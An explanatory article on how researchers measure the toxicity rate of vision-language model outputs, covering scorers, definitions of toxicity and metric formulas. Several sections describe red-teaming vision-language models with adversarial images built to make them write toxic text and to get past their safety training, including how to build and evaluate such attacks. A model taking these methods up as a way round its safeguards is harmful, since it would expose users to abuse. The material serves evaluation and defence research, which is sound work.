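# Measuring the toxicity rate of vision-language model outputs

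## The parts of a toxicity test

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and generates text. Its toxicity rate is the share of its replies that a human or automatic judge labels toxic, meaning roughly hateful, insulting or threatening. Researchers use the rate to compare models and to test whether attacks on a model, or defences against them, have any effect. They measure it by repeating the same short trial many times.

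### One trial

Suppose a tester gives a model a photograph of a crowded bus stop and an unfinished sentence, "The man at the front of the queue turned round and said". The unfinished sentence is the prompt. The text the model adds, perhaps "that the next bus was an hour away", is the continuation. Only the continuation goes to the scorer, because many test prompts are themselves offensive and the score should reflect only what the model wrote.

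The scorer is whatever rates how toxic a text is. It usually returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the remark about the bus might get 0.03. The tester chooses a threshold beforehand, usually 0.5, and counts a text as toxic if it scores above that, so this remark doesn't count as toxic. If the tester runs the same image and sentence again, the model may well write something different, because it normally picks each word partly at random. This time the man might insult the family standing behind him, and if the scorer returns 0.81, that continuation counts as toxic.

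Judging two texts is not enough to estimate a model's toxicity rate reliably. With 200 prompts and five continuations for each, the tester has 1,000 texts to judge. The tester scores each toxic text 1 and every other text 0, then averages the scores. If 70 texts are toxic, the average is 0.07, which is a toxicity rate of 7%.

Many scorers are classifiers, programs trained on comments that people labelled by hand. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and *SGM* (2025) still used it to compare defences for models that read images. Other tests use a language model as the scorer. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a test of models in Singapore's less-resourced languages, GPT-4o-mini labelled each reply "hateful" or "non-hateful", without a score or threshold. Some studies use human raters. For *CausalDetox* (2026), a study of how to make language models less toxic, raters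 read 60 continuations in random order without knowing which model had written each one. Raters who know which model was treated to reduce its toxicity may judge it more leniently.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set up the procedure in *RealToxicityPrompts* for models that read only text. They cut sentences from web pages in half, gave a model the first half and scored what it wrote next. Researchers later applied the procedure to models with vision. *ToViLaG* (2023) measured a range of models that generate text or images, and some of them produced more toxic content than its authors had expected. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) ran the 2020 prompts through three VLMs together with an image designed to bring out harmful text, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*.

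### How an image reaches the language model

Adding a picture to a text test matters because of how most VLMs work, even though the scorer still reads only text. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, which is a language model with a vision system attached. A vision encoder, itself a trained network, turns the image into a series of lists of numbers, one for each patch of the picture. A second component, the projector, converts each list into the format in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes the resulting visual tokens and the prompt's text tokens (words and pieces of words) as a single sequence.

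The image can easily make up most of the model's input. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The prompts that Gehman and colleagues collected average about 12 tokens. When a prompt of that length accompanies one such image, around 95% of the input tokens come from the image.

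The model then writes its reply one token at a time. In the notation of *LRCP* (2026), the probability of a whole reply Y of L tokens is

$$p(Y \mid F^{v}, F^{t}) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^{v}, F^{t}, Y_{1:j-1})$$

where $F^{v}$ stands for the visual tokens, $F^{t}$ for the text tokens and $Y_{1:j-1}$ for what the model has written so far. The visual tokens appear in every factor of the product. A different picture can therefore shift the odds of every word in the reply. An insult that had one chance in ten thousand beside the bus stop might have one in a hundred beside some other picture, and once the model has written it, the insult is part of the context for the next word.

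There is some evidence that the language model handles image patches somewhat like words. Krojer and colleagues took visual tokens inside 15 VLMs and looked for their closest matches among the model's own internal representations of words in sentences. For a patch showing a tall building, one of the closest was "stories", as in a building with many stories. On average, 68% of visual tokens had a match that made sense for the image. This percentage is rough because another AI model judged which matches made sense, and it agreed with human annotators substantially but far from perfectly.

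To test whether the picture changes behaviour in practice, one can hold the text fixed and vary the picture. In *MultiTrust*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) added relevant or irrelevant pictures to tasks that need no image, including toxicity prompts. Across all these tasks and 21 models, irrelevant pictures made behaviour unstable and relevant ones made existing risks worse. Those models are now outdated, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, pairing toxicity prompts with related and unrelated videos. A measured toxicity rate depends on the pictures used in the test as well as on the model.

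### Ordinary use, provocation and attack

The same goes for the prompts. Let $t(x)$ be the chance that a model's reply to an input x (an image plus a text) is toxic, and let $w(x)$ be the share of the test that x makes up. The toxicity rate is then

$$R = \sum_x w(x)\,t(x)$$

and a tester can change R as much as they like by changing the weights, without touching the model.

A tester who wants to know how often a model produces toxic output in ordinary use needs to weight the inputs to match what people actually send. Testing the model under provocation requires inputs that seem likely to draw a toxic response, and testing it under deliberate attack requires an adversary who shapes the inputs to make it fail. The resulting percentages measure different things, even though the trial is the same in all three cases.

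OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that April, shows how much a measured rate can depend on which conversations are tested. OpenAI counts replies that break its own content policies, which is not quite the same as measuring toxicity, but the same reasoning applies. On conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, about 18% of GPT-5.5's replies broke the harassment policy. On a sample meant to resemble everyday traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break it. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, although the model and the policy are the same.

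No fixed factor converts a model's toxicity rate on provocative prompts into its everyday rate, because the everyday rate also depends on how often users send such prompts, which a test on provocative prompts doesn't measure. Suppose a model is toxic on 20% of provocative prompts and on 0.01% of all others. If one everyday prompt in 1,000 is provocative, the everyday rate is 0.03%. If one in 20 is, the everyday rate is about 1%.

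A better score on provocative prompts seems to be weak evidence that a model will be less toxic in everyday use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such scores predict changes in behaviour across OpenAI's releases, and compared them with a simulation. The researchers took real past conversations, had the new model write a new final reply, counted the violations, and later compared this forecast with what happened after release. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The provocative prompts predicted it in 7 of 13, about the same as chance. Thirteen cases are few, and all the models come from the researchers' employer. The simulation also made some large errors, including a forecast that was 21 times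 too low for one misbehaviour unrelated to toxicity.

Even two estimates of ordinary use may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, compared with 56 per 100,000 in the April estimate for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed its simulation method in between and warns against comparing the new forecast with the April estimates. When it simulated both models with the new method, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content from each. OpenAI also excluded conversations with images from the GPT-5.6 forecast, so the forecast doesn't measure how a VLM behaves when users upload pictures.

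The image figures OpenAI publishes come from tests in which text and image together make a disallowed request, so they belong with provocation tests. The figures also vary between cards. On the hate portion, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe replies 1.9% of the time in the April card and 0.1% in the July card. OpenAI cautions generally that it retests older models using more recent versions of them and that its graders and datasets change.

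Toxicity rates under attack also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), an attacker gets n attempts and the model passes only if it stays safe in all of them. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, fifty attempts would break the model about 64% of the time. An attack rate is therefore hard to interpret without the attacker's budget. The rate also depends on which model the attacks were written to break. OpenAI ran a fixed set of attack prompts, and its older models did worse on them than Astra did. OpenAI says this was to be expected, because other AI models had written those prompts specifically to break the older ones.

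### Adversarial images and the attack set

An attacker can target a VLM through its image input. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered or generated to make a model produce output it would otherwise avoid. It may look like coloured noise, or like an ordinary photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice. Its visual tokens enter the model's input sequence as any other image's would, and they change the probabilities of the words that follow.

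To measure the effect of such an image, a tester usually compares its toxicity rate with a benign baseline, which is the rate measured with an ordinary image and the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that even irrelevant pictures disturb a model, so a baseline with no image would not let the tester separate the effect of the attack from the effect of having any picture there.

The other risk is that the attack works only on the material used to build it. Before building an attack, a team collects an attack set of prompts, images and perhaps examples of the text it hopes the model will produce. The team should divide this set before doing anything else. For example, a team might have 100 prompts (far too few for a real test) and one continuation per prompt. It puts 60 prompts in the construction set, which it uses to produce the attack, and 20 in the selection set, which it uses to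 choose among finished versions. It keeps the last 20 untouched as the held-out set.

The team then produces five adversarial images. On the construction set, the best of them gets toxic continuations from 51 of the 60 prompts (85%), but this overstates its success because the team made the image with those same prompts. On the selection set, the five images succeed on 8, 9, 9, 10 and 13 of the 20 prompts, and the team keeps the one with 13 (65%). This rate is also biased upward, because with so few prompts the scores differ partly by luck, and the highest of five tends to be a lucky one. The team then runs the chosen image once on the held-out set, which it has not used until now, and gets toxic continuations from 9 of the 20 prompts (45%). An ordinary photograph with the same prompts gets 2 (10%). The result to report is 45%, against a benign baseline of 10%.

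If the team is disappointed by the 45% and tries a sixth image on the same 20 prompts, those prompts become a second selection set. The team then needs new prompts to get an unbiased final figure.

Defences need the same care, because a model can learn to resist the specific examples its developers later test it on. Gehman and colleagues kept the text they used to make a model less toxic separate from their test prompts. OpenAI took half of the fixed attack prompts in the Astra tests from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data, to see whether the tested model's resistance extended beyond the attackers it had trained against.

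## What counts as toxic

Setting prompts aside for a final test gives an unbiased toxicity rate, but only under the scorer's definition of toxicity. Researchers disagree on what that definition should be, though many of theirs are based on the one Jigsaw wrote for Perspective API.

### Perspective's definition

According to Perspective API's *How it Works* page, a text is toxic if it is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also returns scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit content. Each score estimates how likely a reader is to think the comment has that attribute. A comment that scores 0.9 is therefore not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.6, as Rieder and Skop (2021) point out in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, their study of how Jigsaw built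 the service.

Under this definition, a comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive someone away. The crowdworkers who labelled the training data had a looser instruction, which described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Rieder and Skop report that at least ten workers rated each comment, without the surrounding conversation, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

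Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise this mismatch in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. They argue that the model learned from labels that don't fit the definition its users read. In their reading, the published definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave, while the annotation scheme requires only one of these two criteria.

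The two versions differ on every comment that meets exactly one criterion. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 60 are rude and drive people away, 90 are rude but drive nobody away (such as banter between friends), and 30 are courteous but drive people away (such as a mild remark that newcomers of a certain faith will never really belong in the town). The definition counts only the first group, which gives a toxicity rate of 6%, while the annotation scheme counts all three, which gives 18%. The real gap may be smaller, because the word "otherwise" suggests that Jigsaw assumed rude comments drive people away anyway. Outsiders would find this hard to check, since Jigsaw left much of the annotation process undocumented.

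The evidence on whether toxic comments drive people away is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. They also cite a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger reply trees than other conversations. These results don't quite refute the definition, because some people can leave a discussion while more join it. But it then matters whose leaving counts. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. A VLM's output often isn't part of any discussion. If the model has completed half a sentence about a bus queue, for example, the rater has to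 imagine a conversation in which someone posts the result.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day. Researchers have copied the definition, often with small changes, into prompts for language models that score toxicity. One prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) keeps the "and" wording and asks for a yes or a no. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) includes speech that merely "may" make the other person withdraw, and Google Cloud's *Moderate text* drops the clause about leaving. A language model that applies the "and" wording literally should flag fewer texts than Perspective does, even if both apply their own standards correctly.

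### Hate speech, harmful assistance and failure to refuse

Hartmann and colleagues distinguish toxicity from hate speech by the target. Toxicity covers rude or unreasonable language in general, while hate speech attacks people over a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. If a man at a bus stop calls the family behind him idiots, his remark is toxic but isn't hate speech. If he says that people of their religion should have to walk, that is hate speech, even if he says it politely.

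Polite or coded hate is common in research datasets. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) treats hate speech and toxicity as separate tasks with separate datasets. About 87% of the hateful sentences are implicit, compared with 35% of the toxic ones. The researchers also told their models that polite disagreement is not toxic. That instruction is sensible for ordinary arguments, but it might lead the models to miss the remark about the bus.

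*TriEval* (2026) merges the two ideas by describing toxicity as inappropriate, offensive or hateful content aimed at specific groups. This definition excludes an insult to one person for being slow to find his change.

Harmful assistance is practical help with hurting someone, such as a clear, polite guide to emptying a pensioner's bank account. The harm comes from what a reader can do with the text, and the wording can be inoffensive. A toxicity scorer that works as intended should therefore give the guide a low score.

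A model fails to refuse when it goes along with a request that its developer wants it to decline. Nobody can judge that from the reply alone. The same list of insults might go to a moderator who needs examples for training staff or to a user who wants to torment a classmate, and the developer may want the model to help only the moderator. Many toxicity tests contain no request to refuse, since the prompt is an unfinished sentence.

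These differences also affect the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets what they wanted. This rate may be close to the toxicity rate if the attacker wants insults, but an attacker who wants the guide to the pensioner's account can succeed every time while the toxicity rate stays at zero.

### Hard cases

It seems better to measure dangerous falsehoods separately from toxicity, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a model with a 5% toxicity rate is abusive or gives dangerous medical advice. Suppose a model kindly tells a man with diabetes that he can stop taking insulin once he feels better. The advice could kill him, but it isn't rude, and he is unlikely to leave the conversation over it. One could stretch "unreasonable" to cover it, and some researchers do use "toxic" that broadly. The labels in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models*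 (2025) include illegal activity, economic harm and health misdiagnosis. The policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) covers false claims that serve to marginalise or harm specific groups, so a lie about a minority spreading disease would count, but the insulin advice probably wouldn't.

Friendly swearing raises the opposite problem. "Bloody hell, that was brilliant" is unlikely to drive anyone away, so it isn't toxic under the "and" definition. Under the "or" definition, it is toxic if the rater finds swearing rude in itself. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of research on software developers' conversations, quotes a 2020 definition under which any swearing makes a conversation toxic. It also discusses a developer's complaint that something was a "pain in the ass", which other people would read as harmless grumbling. Automatic scorers have tended to treat swearing as toxic. Surge AI,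 a data-labelling company, reported that 61% of its examples of harmless profanity scored above 0.9 on Perspective. A model that uses friendly swearing could therefore have a high toxicity rate without insulting anyone.

A refusal can score as toxic too. A model asked to insult a colleague with a slur might repeat the slur while declining to use it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and the model has only mentioned the slur. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to replies that quote hateful language to oppose it, which classifiers wrongly flag. The model's reply is neither hate speech nor harmful assistance, and it is the refusal its developer wanted. There is still some case for calling it toxic, because the slur may upset a reader even in a refusal. A developer who takes that view can train the model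 to refuse without repeating the word, but shouldn't count the reply as a failure to refuse.

The sentence "I am a gay man" is an easier case because none of these definitions makes it toxic, so a high score is an error by the scorer. Early versions of Perspective made this error. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found a related one, in which a sentence agreeing with the previous comment scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man". More recently, two other classifiers marked as toxic about 8% and 31% of the harmless examples of queer slang in *SLAyiNG* (2025).

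### When the meaning depends on the image

Some captions are demeaning only when read with the picture. For example, a VLM might write the caption "Somebody left the zoo gate open". This is a mild joke under a photograph of a zebra on a motorway, but under a photograph of a family waiting for a bus, it calls the family animals.

A text-only scorer can't tell these cases apart, because it never receives the picture. Let $y$ be the caption, $v_1$ the photograph of the zebra, and $v_2$ the photograph of the family. A person who judges the pairs $(v_1, y)$ and $(v_2, y)$ finds only the second toxic, but the scorer computes $s(y)$ both times and returns the same number. Changing the threshold doesn't help, since any threshold that flags the caption under the family also flags it under the zebra. More training on text doesn't help either, because the difference between the two cases is in the photographs.

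In *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models detect meanings of this kind. They used AI agents to produce pairs of images and texts and to replace explicit cues with innocent-looking ones over several rounds. They kept the pairs whose hidden meaning human annotators confirmed, which left 2,122 pairs in ten categories. OpenAI's moderation classifier rated the images and texts as almost harmless when scored separately, with averages of 0.0029 for the images and 0.000118 for the texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

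The researchers then gave the complete pairs to six models that accept images. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 74% of the pairs as toxic, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 42%, GPT-4o 27% and the small open model Qwen 2.5-VL 2%. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a scorer can receive the picture and still fail to recognise that the pair is toxic.

Wu and colleagues also scored how well each pair hides its meaning. A model starts from what the image shows and what the text mentions, and follows chains of association from both (white powder to cocaine, for instance) until it reaches a combination that counts as toxic. Each step has a probability, and the covertness of the pair is

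$$c = 1 - \hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the product of the probabilities along the two chains. If the image needs one step with probability 0.5 and the text one step with probability 0.4, then $\hat{p}$ is 0.2 and c is 0.8, which is where the researchers' "high" band begins. GPT-4o detected 52% of the pairs in the low band and 23% in the high band.

The models detected many more of the toxic pairs when they were also given these chains of association. Gemma 3's detection rate rose from 26% to 79%. But every pair in that test was toxic, so a model that called everything toxic would have scored 100%. When Wu and colleagues mixed in harmless pairs, the chains raised Gemma 3's accuracy on their own dataset from 42% to 55% but lowered it on two others, from 65% to 54% and from 74% to 49%. They accept the extra false alarms because they consider missed toxicity the worse error. In measuring a toxicity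 rate, the two errors matter equally, because a false alarm raises the rate by as much as a miss lowers it.

Their idea of toxicity is also broad. One example hints at a drug sale and another at weapons smuggling, but neither insults anyone. The detection rates therefore measure how often models miss many kinds of hidden meaning, and the rate for demeaning captions alone could be higher or lower.

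### Different quantities called "toxicity rate"

A toxicity rate defined as the share of texts above a classifier's threshold still depends on what the classifier learned to detect. The "overall toxicity rate" in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) comes from a classifier built to detect subtle hate speech, and the prompts concern 13 minority groups, so it is closer to a hate-speech rate. The "hateful response rate" in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* is broader than its name suggests, because it is the percentage of replies that are toxic or hateful.

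In other papers, a language model grades each reply against a long list of forbidden content. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) uses "toxicity rate" for the share of replies that GPT-5 labelled "jailbroken" under a policy that also covers malware and misinformation. By this measure, MiniGPT-4 with an ordinary image did worse than BLIP-2 (46.7% against 30.0%). Perspective scores had put the two models in the opposite order, but on different prompts.

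A table that puts a classifier-based rate next to a "jailbroken" rate compares two different things. The jailbroken rate can rise because a model has politely explained how to write malware, and the classifier-based rate can rise because it has started to swear. Hartmann and colleagues found individual studies with a similar mismatch, in which researchers used Perspective's toxicity score to answer a question about the safety of language models without noting that toxicity and safety differ.

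### From a higher rate to failed safety training

Take the team from the earlier example, whose adversarial image drew toxic continuations from 9 of 20 held-out prompts, while an ordinary photograph drew them from 2. It is tempting to conclude that the model's safety training failed. (Safety training is the stage in which developers teach a model to decline harmful requests and avoid abusive language.) The argument needs four premises:

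1. The model wrote more toxic text.
2. The developers had trained it not to write that kind of text.
3. The text increased because the training stopped working.
4. If the training stops working for toxic language, it has failed as safety training.

The first premise can be false even though the measured rate rose. If five of the nine continuations are refusals that quote an offensive prompt, the image produced only four toxic texts to the photograph's two, and most of the difference disappears. The scorer might also have changed between the two measurements, as Perspective did when Jigsaw retrained it without notice. The team can easily check both possibilities by scoring both sets of continuations on the same day and reading all eleven flagged texts. If nine of them are insults or threats, the first premise holds.

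The second premise is less secure because developers may allow some toxic language. A model that continues a story about an angry man in a queue may have him shout an insult, and its developer may accept that because fiction includes rude characters. Training a model to decline harmful requests need not affect this. But developers do prohibit some toxic language, and OpenAI's system cards list harassment and hate among the things its models should not produce. The team should therefore count again, including only continuations that break the developer's own policy. If the rate still rises, the premise holds for those texts.

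To test the third premise, the team would need a version of the same model without the safety training. Suppose that version is toxic on 50% of the prompts with the ordinary photograph and 85% with the adversarial image, while the trained model goes from 10% to 45%. The image then adds 35 percentage points with or without the training, and the training still removes 40 points in both conditions. If the untrained version instead goes from 50% to only 60%, the training's benefit shrinks from 40 points to 15, and it makes sense to say that the image has largely undone the training.

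If "failed" means that the model isn't safe enough under attack, it's fair to say that the comparison hardly matters, since a user gets an insult from nearly half the prompts either way. But that rate doesn't show that the attack caused the failure by disabling the training. Researchers outside a company often can't test that claim because they have no access to the untrained version.

The fourth premise is wrong because safety training is meant to prevent more than toxic language. A model may swear at the user but still refuse to explain how to empty the pensioner's account, or it may explain this politely and have a toxicity rate of zero. An image that can break one trained behaviour might also break others, which is a good reason to run the other test, with harmful requests and a scorer that judges whether the model complied. Until the team runs that test, its nine continuations support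 a conclusion only about toxic language.

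## How scores become a toxicity rate

Two teams that agree on what counts as toxic and use the same scorer on the same model can still report very different toxicity rates. This is because a test with several continuations per prompt produces thousands of scores, and teams can reasonably reduce them to a single number in more than one way.

### Four rates from one set of scores

Suppose a tester gives a model N inputs and draws k continuations for each. Let $s_{ij}$ be the toxicity score of continuation j for input i, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and for 0 if it is false. The toxic fraction is the share of all the texts that score above the threshold:

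$$\mathrm{TF} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[s_{ij}>\tau]$$

The toxicity rate measures how often a user would get a toxic reply if they sent one of these inputs, picked at random, and read one reply.

The toxicity probability is the share of inputs that yield at least one toxic text in k samples:

$$\mathrm{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\max_j s_{ij}>\tau\big]$$

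This fits a user who asks for k replies to the same prompt and minds if any of them is toxic. The expected maximum toxicity has no threshold. It is the highest score for each input, averaged over the inputs:

$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s_{ij}$$

Gehman and colleagues used the last two measures in their 2020 test, with k = 25, and took a higher expected maximum to mean that the model's worst texts are more toxic. That is true only in a limited sense, because a higher Perspective score doesn't necessarily mean a more severely toxic text. The expected maximum is the probability of toxicity that Perspective assigns, on average, to the highest-scoring text in each batch.

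The fourth rate is for scorers that return several scores per text. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which presents a method for testing language models for toxicity, uses six of Perspective's attributes. The six scores don't have to add up to 1, since a text can be an insult and a threat at once. If $s_{ij}^{(a)}$ is the score for attribute a, the "any attribute" rate is

$$R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[\max_a s_{ij}^{(a)}>\tau\big]$$

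One toxicity rate is the share of replies that score above a set threshold on at least one attribute. Qi and colleagues reported this kind of rate for their adversarial images.

These numbers can differ widely for the same texts. Say the model continues the sentence about the man at the bus stop four times, with scores of 0.03, 0.81, 0.10 and 0.06, and continues another sentence four times, with scores of 0.04, 0.12, 0.45 and 0.07. One of the eight texts scores above 0.5, so the toxic fraction is 12.5%. One of the two prompts produced a toxic text, so the toxicity probability is 50%. The highest scores for the two prompts are 0.81 and 0.45, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.63. If the text that scored 0.45 also gets 0.7 for profanity because it contains some friendly swearing, the "any attribute" rate is 25%.

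Some researchers report the plain average of the scores, which is 0.21 here. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) does this for replies to jailbreak prompts, and *SGM* plots one minus the average. An average of 0.2 could come from a model whose replies all score 0.2, below the threshold, or from one where a fifth of the replies score 1 and the rest score 0.

The names of these metrics don't reliably indicate what a paper calculated. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), the toxicity "Prob." column gives the share of outputs above 0.5, which is the toxic fraction. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) describes the toxicity probability as an average score and the expected maximum toxicity as the highest score a model could reach. For Mistral 7B on toxic prompts, it reports a toxicity probability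 of 99.5% and an expected maximum toxicity of 0.86. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the descriptions can't both be right. The numbers would make sense under the 2020 definitions, but the paper gives no formula to confirm that it used them.

### Two models with the same toxic fraction

Suppose model A has a 3% chance of writing something toxic on each prompt, while model B always writes something toxic on 3% of the prompts and never on the others. Both have a toxic fraction of 3%.

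Now draw k continuations per prompt. For a prompt on which the chance of a toxic text is p, the chance that one continuation is harmless is 1 − p. The continuations are independent draws, so the chance that all k are harmless is $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one toxic text is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 25 samples, model A's toxicity probability is $1-0.97^{25}$, or about 53%. For model B, the formula gives 1 on the bad prompts (p = 1) and 0 on the rest (p = 0), so its toxicity probability is 3% however many samples the tester draws.

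| Samples per prompt (k) | Toxicity probability, model A | Toxicity probability, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 25 | 53% | 3% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% |

The expected maximum toxicity also differs between the models. At k = 25, it is about 0.50 for A and 0.08 for B if toxic texts score 0.9 and all others score 0.05.

A isn't necessarily the worse model. Someone who asks once is equally likely to get a toxic reply from either. Someone who keeps pressing "regenerate" is more likely to get one from A, because any prompt can produce one. But an attacker who learns which prompts make B toxic can get a toxic reply every time, and if those prompts all mention one religion, then only people who ask about that religion get the toxic replies that make up B's 3%. B is probably easier to fix, since its developer can check what the bad prompts have in common.

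Real models fall between A and B. For a given toxic fraction, the toxicity probability is highest when every prompt carries the same risk, as with A, and lowest when the risk is all or nothing, as with B. The two rates together can therefore show how evenly a model's risk is distributed. Gehman and colleagues found a toxicity probability of 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, reran the same small model with one continuation per prompt and found that about 4.2% of the texts were toxic. If every prompt carried a 4.2% risk, 25 samples would give a toxicity probability of about 66%. The lower figure of 48% suggests that some prompts are riskier than others. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams used different subsets of the prompts and Jigsaw changed Perspective between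 the studies.

The 4.2% and 48% figures are compatible and describe nearly the same behaviour, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might conclude that GPT-2 had become much safer.

Google's developers found the same effect in GLaM, a language model from 2021. They drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. Among prompts with low toxicity scores, the highest score in each batch of 25 was spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 for one version of the model. The developers concluded that even a harmless prompt was very likely to yield some continuation that most people would call toxic. An even spread puts about half of the highest scores above 0.5, and a model would produce the same share if each continuation had a 2.7% chance of scoring above 0.5, whatever the prompt. The warning is fair for a product that shows users 25 suggestions at once, but a product that shows one would display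 toxic text much less often.

### The number of samples, the threshold and the attributes

The expected maximum toxicity also rises with k, because a larger batch has more chances to include a high score. Gehman and colleagues had GPT-2 write 10,000 texts without any prompt and repeatedly drew random batches from them. The highest score averaged 0.44 in batches of 25 and 0.65 in batches of 100, although the model, the pool of texts and the scorer were the same.

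A comparison can mix different values of k without readers noticing. In the same paper, the researchers tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One of them, PPLM, steers the model away from toxic text while it writes. It was so slow that they drew only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, 17%, followed by a version of GPT-2 with extra training on non-toxic text, at 23%. The caption of the results table gives 25 samples for every method, so it isn't clear whether the researchers adjusted for the difference. If they didn't, PPLM's toxicity probability at 25 samples could be anything from 17% (if its risk is all or nothing, as with model B) to 37% (if every prompt carries the same risk), and it might rank second.

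Raising the threshold can only lower the toxic fraction and the toxicity probability, but by different amounts for different models. Suppose 20% of one model's replies are mildly rude and score 0.55, while 10% of another model's replies are threats and score 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the first model has the higher rate, 20% against 10%. With a threshold of 0.8, the first model's rate is zero and the second model's is still 10%.

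Papers also differ on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as toxic. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, noticed that the 2020 paper counts scores of 0.5 and above, while its code counts only scores above 0.5. This hardly matters for a classifier that returns many decimal places, but when the score is the share of four raters who call the text toxic, every two-two split scores exactly 0.5.

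Adding attributes can only raise the "any attribute" rate. If $R_a$ is the toxic fraction for attribute a alone, then

$$\max_a R_a \;\le\; R_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \sum_a R_a$$

If each of six attributes flags 2% of a model's texts, the "any attribute" rate is 2% when all six flag the same texts, 12% when they never flag the same text, and about 11% when the flags are independent. In the independent case, a tester who draws 25 samples per prompt and counts every prompt with at least one flag could report up to 95%. The same model could therefore have a published rate of 2%, 11% or 95% without any error in the calculation. False alarms add up in the same way, since each extra attribute gives the scorer another chance to flag a harmless text.

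### Decoding and the text under judgement

Decoding settings determine how a program picks each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so a tester who draws 25 samples gets 25 copies of the same text, and the toxicity probability and the toxic fraction become equal. Model A, whose harmless continuations are far more likely than its toxic ones, would probably have a toxicity rate of zero under greedy decoding.

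Most of these studies use top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *ToViLaG* compared greedy decoding, top-p sampling and two other methods on GIT, an image-captioning model, and top-p sampling produced the most toxic captions. Chatbot users ordinarily get randomly sampled text, so a test with greedy decoding can miss toxic outputs that users will see.

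Settings can interact, as they did in HELM, a public benchmark for language models. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, HELM in 2023 drew five continuations per prompt, with settings that would make some models write nearly the same text each time. It also counted identical toxic texts once but still divided by five. A model that wrote the same insult five times would therefore have a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt, although every reply was toxic. If model B repeated itself like this, its overall toxic fraction would fall from 3% to 0.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues warn against comparing HELM's toxicity results with those of studies that followed the 2020 procedure.

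The length limit matters because a longer text has more room for an insult, and because length itself may affect the score. Gehman and colleagues allowed 20 tokens per continuation, and GLaM's developers allowed 100. Surana and colleagues allowed 20 in most of their tests but 30 when they looked for subtle hate speech, which they thought would need more words.

A defence can also come with its own decoding settings. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, which uses two helper models, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless ones, to influence each word the main model picks. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.2% to zero. But with DExperts they also penalised repeated words, because the text had become repetitive, and the settings they list for the plain model include no such penalty. The penalty probably explains little of the drop, but a clean comparison would apply it both with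 and without DExperts.

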